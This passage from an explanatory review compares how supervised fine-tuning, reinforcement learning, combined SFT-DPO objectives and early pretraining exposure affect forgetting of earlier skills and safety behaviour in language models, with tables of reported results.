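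To find out why reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a network on digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how well it still recognised clothing. Forgetting depended on the KL divergence in the same way for both methods. When they chose the correct labels that kept the divergence as small as possible, SFT on those labels forgot even less than reinforcement learning. The advantage therefore comes from the answers a model trains towards, not from the algorithm.

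When a language model with 3 billion parameters was trained on maths, science questions or tool use, reinforcement learning left its scores on older tests almost unchanged. When SFT reached similar scores on the new tasks, the model's older abilities got worse. KL divergence was less closely related to forgetting here, explaining 71% of the variation.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models forget safety as well as other skills. They trained a model on one task, then tested it on the other tasks, as well as on competition maths and two safety datasets. For SFT they used correct answers written by a larger Llama model, and for reinforcement learning they used GRPO. The table gives changes in percentage points. Its third and fifth columns show the average loss on the other tasks, where a negative number means an improvement.

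| Model and new task | SFT, gain | SFT, loss elsewhere | GRPO, gain | GRPO, loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exam questions | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, exam questions | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
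| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Lowering the learning rate in SFT reduced forgetting, but the model learned less of the new task, even with more passes through the data. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues also found cases where KL divergence did not predict forgetting, so they disagree with Shenfeld and colleagues about how generally it does.

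A model fine-tuned on its own answers needs new ones as training proceeds. SFT on correct answers that the model wrote once, before training, still caused severe forgetting. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing and learned the task about as well or better. This takes less compute than reinforcement learning, which needs new answers at every update.

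Both methods require a way to score answers, which a small set of demonstrations does not provide. In these experiments a program could check whether an answer was correct. For most alignment data, a preference model would have to supply the scores, and some of them would be wrong. The method may also leave first-stage biases in place if the reward does not penalise them. For example, a model that learned from votes to write long answers would probably keep writing them if length didn't affect the reward.

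### Training on both objectives together

Developers can also give up the sequence and train on both datasets at once. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, combine SFT and DPO in one loss:

mixed loss = λ × DPO loss + (1 − λ) × SFT loss

where λ is between 0 and 1. In a simplified model, they prove that there are datasets for which DPO followed by SFT stays a fixed distance above the lowest possible mixed loss, however long both stages last. The second stage considers only its own loss, so more training doesn't lead it to a compromise. The theorem covers DPO followed by SFT, as when someone fine-tunes an aligned model, but they argue that the more common order has the same weakness. DPO's penalty can't prevent this forgetting, in their view, because the preference data differs from the SFT data.

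Computing both losses at every update lengthened training by up to 58% on Llama-3 8B. ALRIGHT takes less compute because it chooses one loss at random before each update, picking DPO with probability λ. On average, its updates are the same as those of the mixed loss, and its distance from the best compromise between the two losses shrinks towards zero as training continues. A variant called MAXRIGHT usually trains on whichever loss is further above its own minimum, after weighting by λ.

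They compared the methods on Llama-3 8B, using a human preference dataset and Alpaca instructions answered by GPT-4. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred each model's response to the one in the preference dataset.

| Share of training on DPO | In sequence | Mixed loss | ALRIGHT | MAXRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 57.2% | 81.9% | 88.3% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 65.6% | 84.2% | 85.8% | 86.1% |
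| 75% | 59.4% | 88.4% | 87.3% | 83.8% |

These are large gains in preferred behaviour, though the win rate doesn't measure safety separately. On MMLU, ALRIGHT ranged from slightly worse than the sequence to 2.8 points better. Harmon classifies the forgetting in this work as low.

The theorem matters most when both datasets should influence the final model. If the first contains systematic errors that the second corrects, the developer doesn't want a compromise between them, and joint training lets those errors permanently affect the model.

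### Introducing the scarce data early

Feng and colleagues changed the first stage instead of the second. They trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters in three stages: pretraining on general web text, training on a scarce dataset of up to 300 million tokens, and fine-tuning on 200 million tokens of different data, as a later user might do. The scarce dataset was either music or instructions, and the fine-tuning data was either chemistry or the other of those two. In some runs, they also mixed scarce data into pretraining.

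A closer study of music followed by chemistry varied how much of the music data the 135-million-parameter model saw during pretraining. The second stage always continued until the model stopped improving on music, and by then the early data made almost no difference to the loss on music. After the chemistry stage, however, models that had seen more music during pretraining had forgotten less of it.

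Those models had also seen more music in total, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a single pass over the music data, divided between the first two stages. Saving all of it for the second stage gave the best result immediately after that stage, while moving some into pretraining gave better retention after the third. Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split is between the two extremes. They also report that retention improved consistently as more of the music data was moved into pretraining, so the argument against moving all of it there is based mainly on the result right after the second stage.

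In models with 135 million parameters, early exposure improved the trade-off between retention and later learning in all four pipelines, across many training settings. It also helped the models keep more of what they had learned from general web text in the first stage. Results were similar at 1 billion parameters, except that starting with the FLAN instruction dataset did not clearly improve the trade-off between remembering instructions and learning the third dataset. A more modern instruction mixture did improve it.

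Replay and dropout in the second stage added to the benefit in the small models. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, which discourages the model from relying too heavily on any one part. In the larger model, dropout still improved retention of the scarce data but often worsened performance on general text. Replay preserved performance on general text but added little to retention of the scarce data. The combination gave the best balance between retaining the scarce data and learning the third dataset.

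Feng and colleagues use a two-layer linear network to explain why early exposure helps. In the simplest case, the strength of a feature is the product of two weights, w₁ × w₂. The update to each weight is proportional to the other, so if both are zero, neither can grow. Pretraining on web text alone leaves the features specific to the scarce data at zero. The second stage then has to change features that other tasks share, and later fine-tuning overwrites those changes. A little early exposure to the scarce data makes the specific features nonzero, so they can grow, and later training on unrelated data doesn't change them. The one-parameter model, in which careful labels are wasted at the start, has no separate features to protect.

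The explanation assumes that the later data doesn't use the specific features. That may be less true of safety training, because a model probably uses some of the same features to decide whether to help with harmful and harmless requests.

A test on the public model OLMo 2 7B gave a similar result. Among instruction examples the model had learned equally well, fine-tuning on chemistry caused about a quarter as much forgetting of those already familiar after pretraining as of unfamiliar ones. This is weaker evidence than the controlled runs because familiar examples may differ in other ways.

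These experiments all measured loss rather than alignment behaviour, and their third stage never used preference training or reinforcement learning. The closest behavioural evidence is Maini and colleagues' finding that safety text in pretraining has a lasting benefit. Early exposure also requires control over pretraining, which most developers don't have. They could instead mix some of their high-quality data into a noisy fine-tuning stage, but Feng and colleagues did not test whether that gives the same protection.
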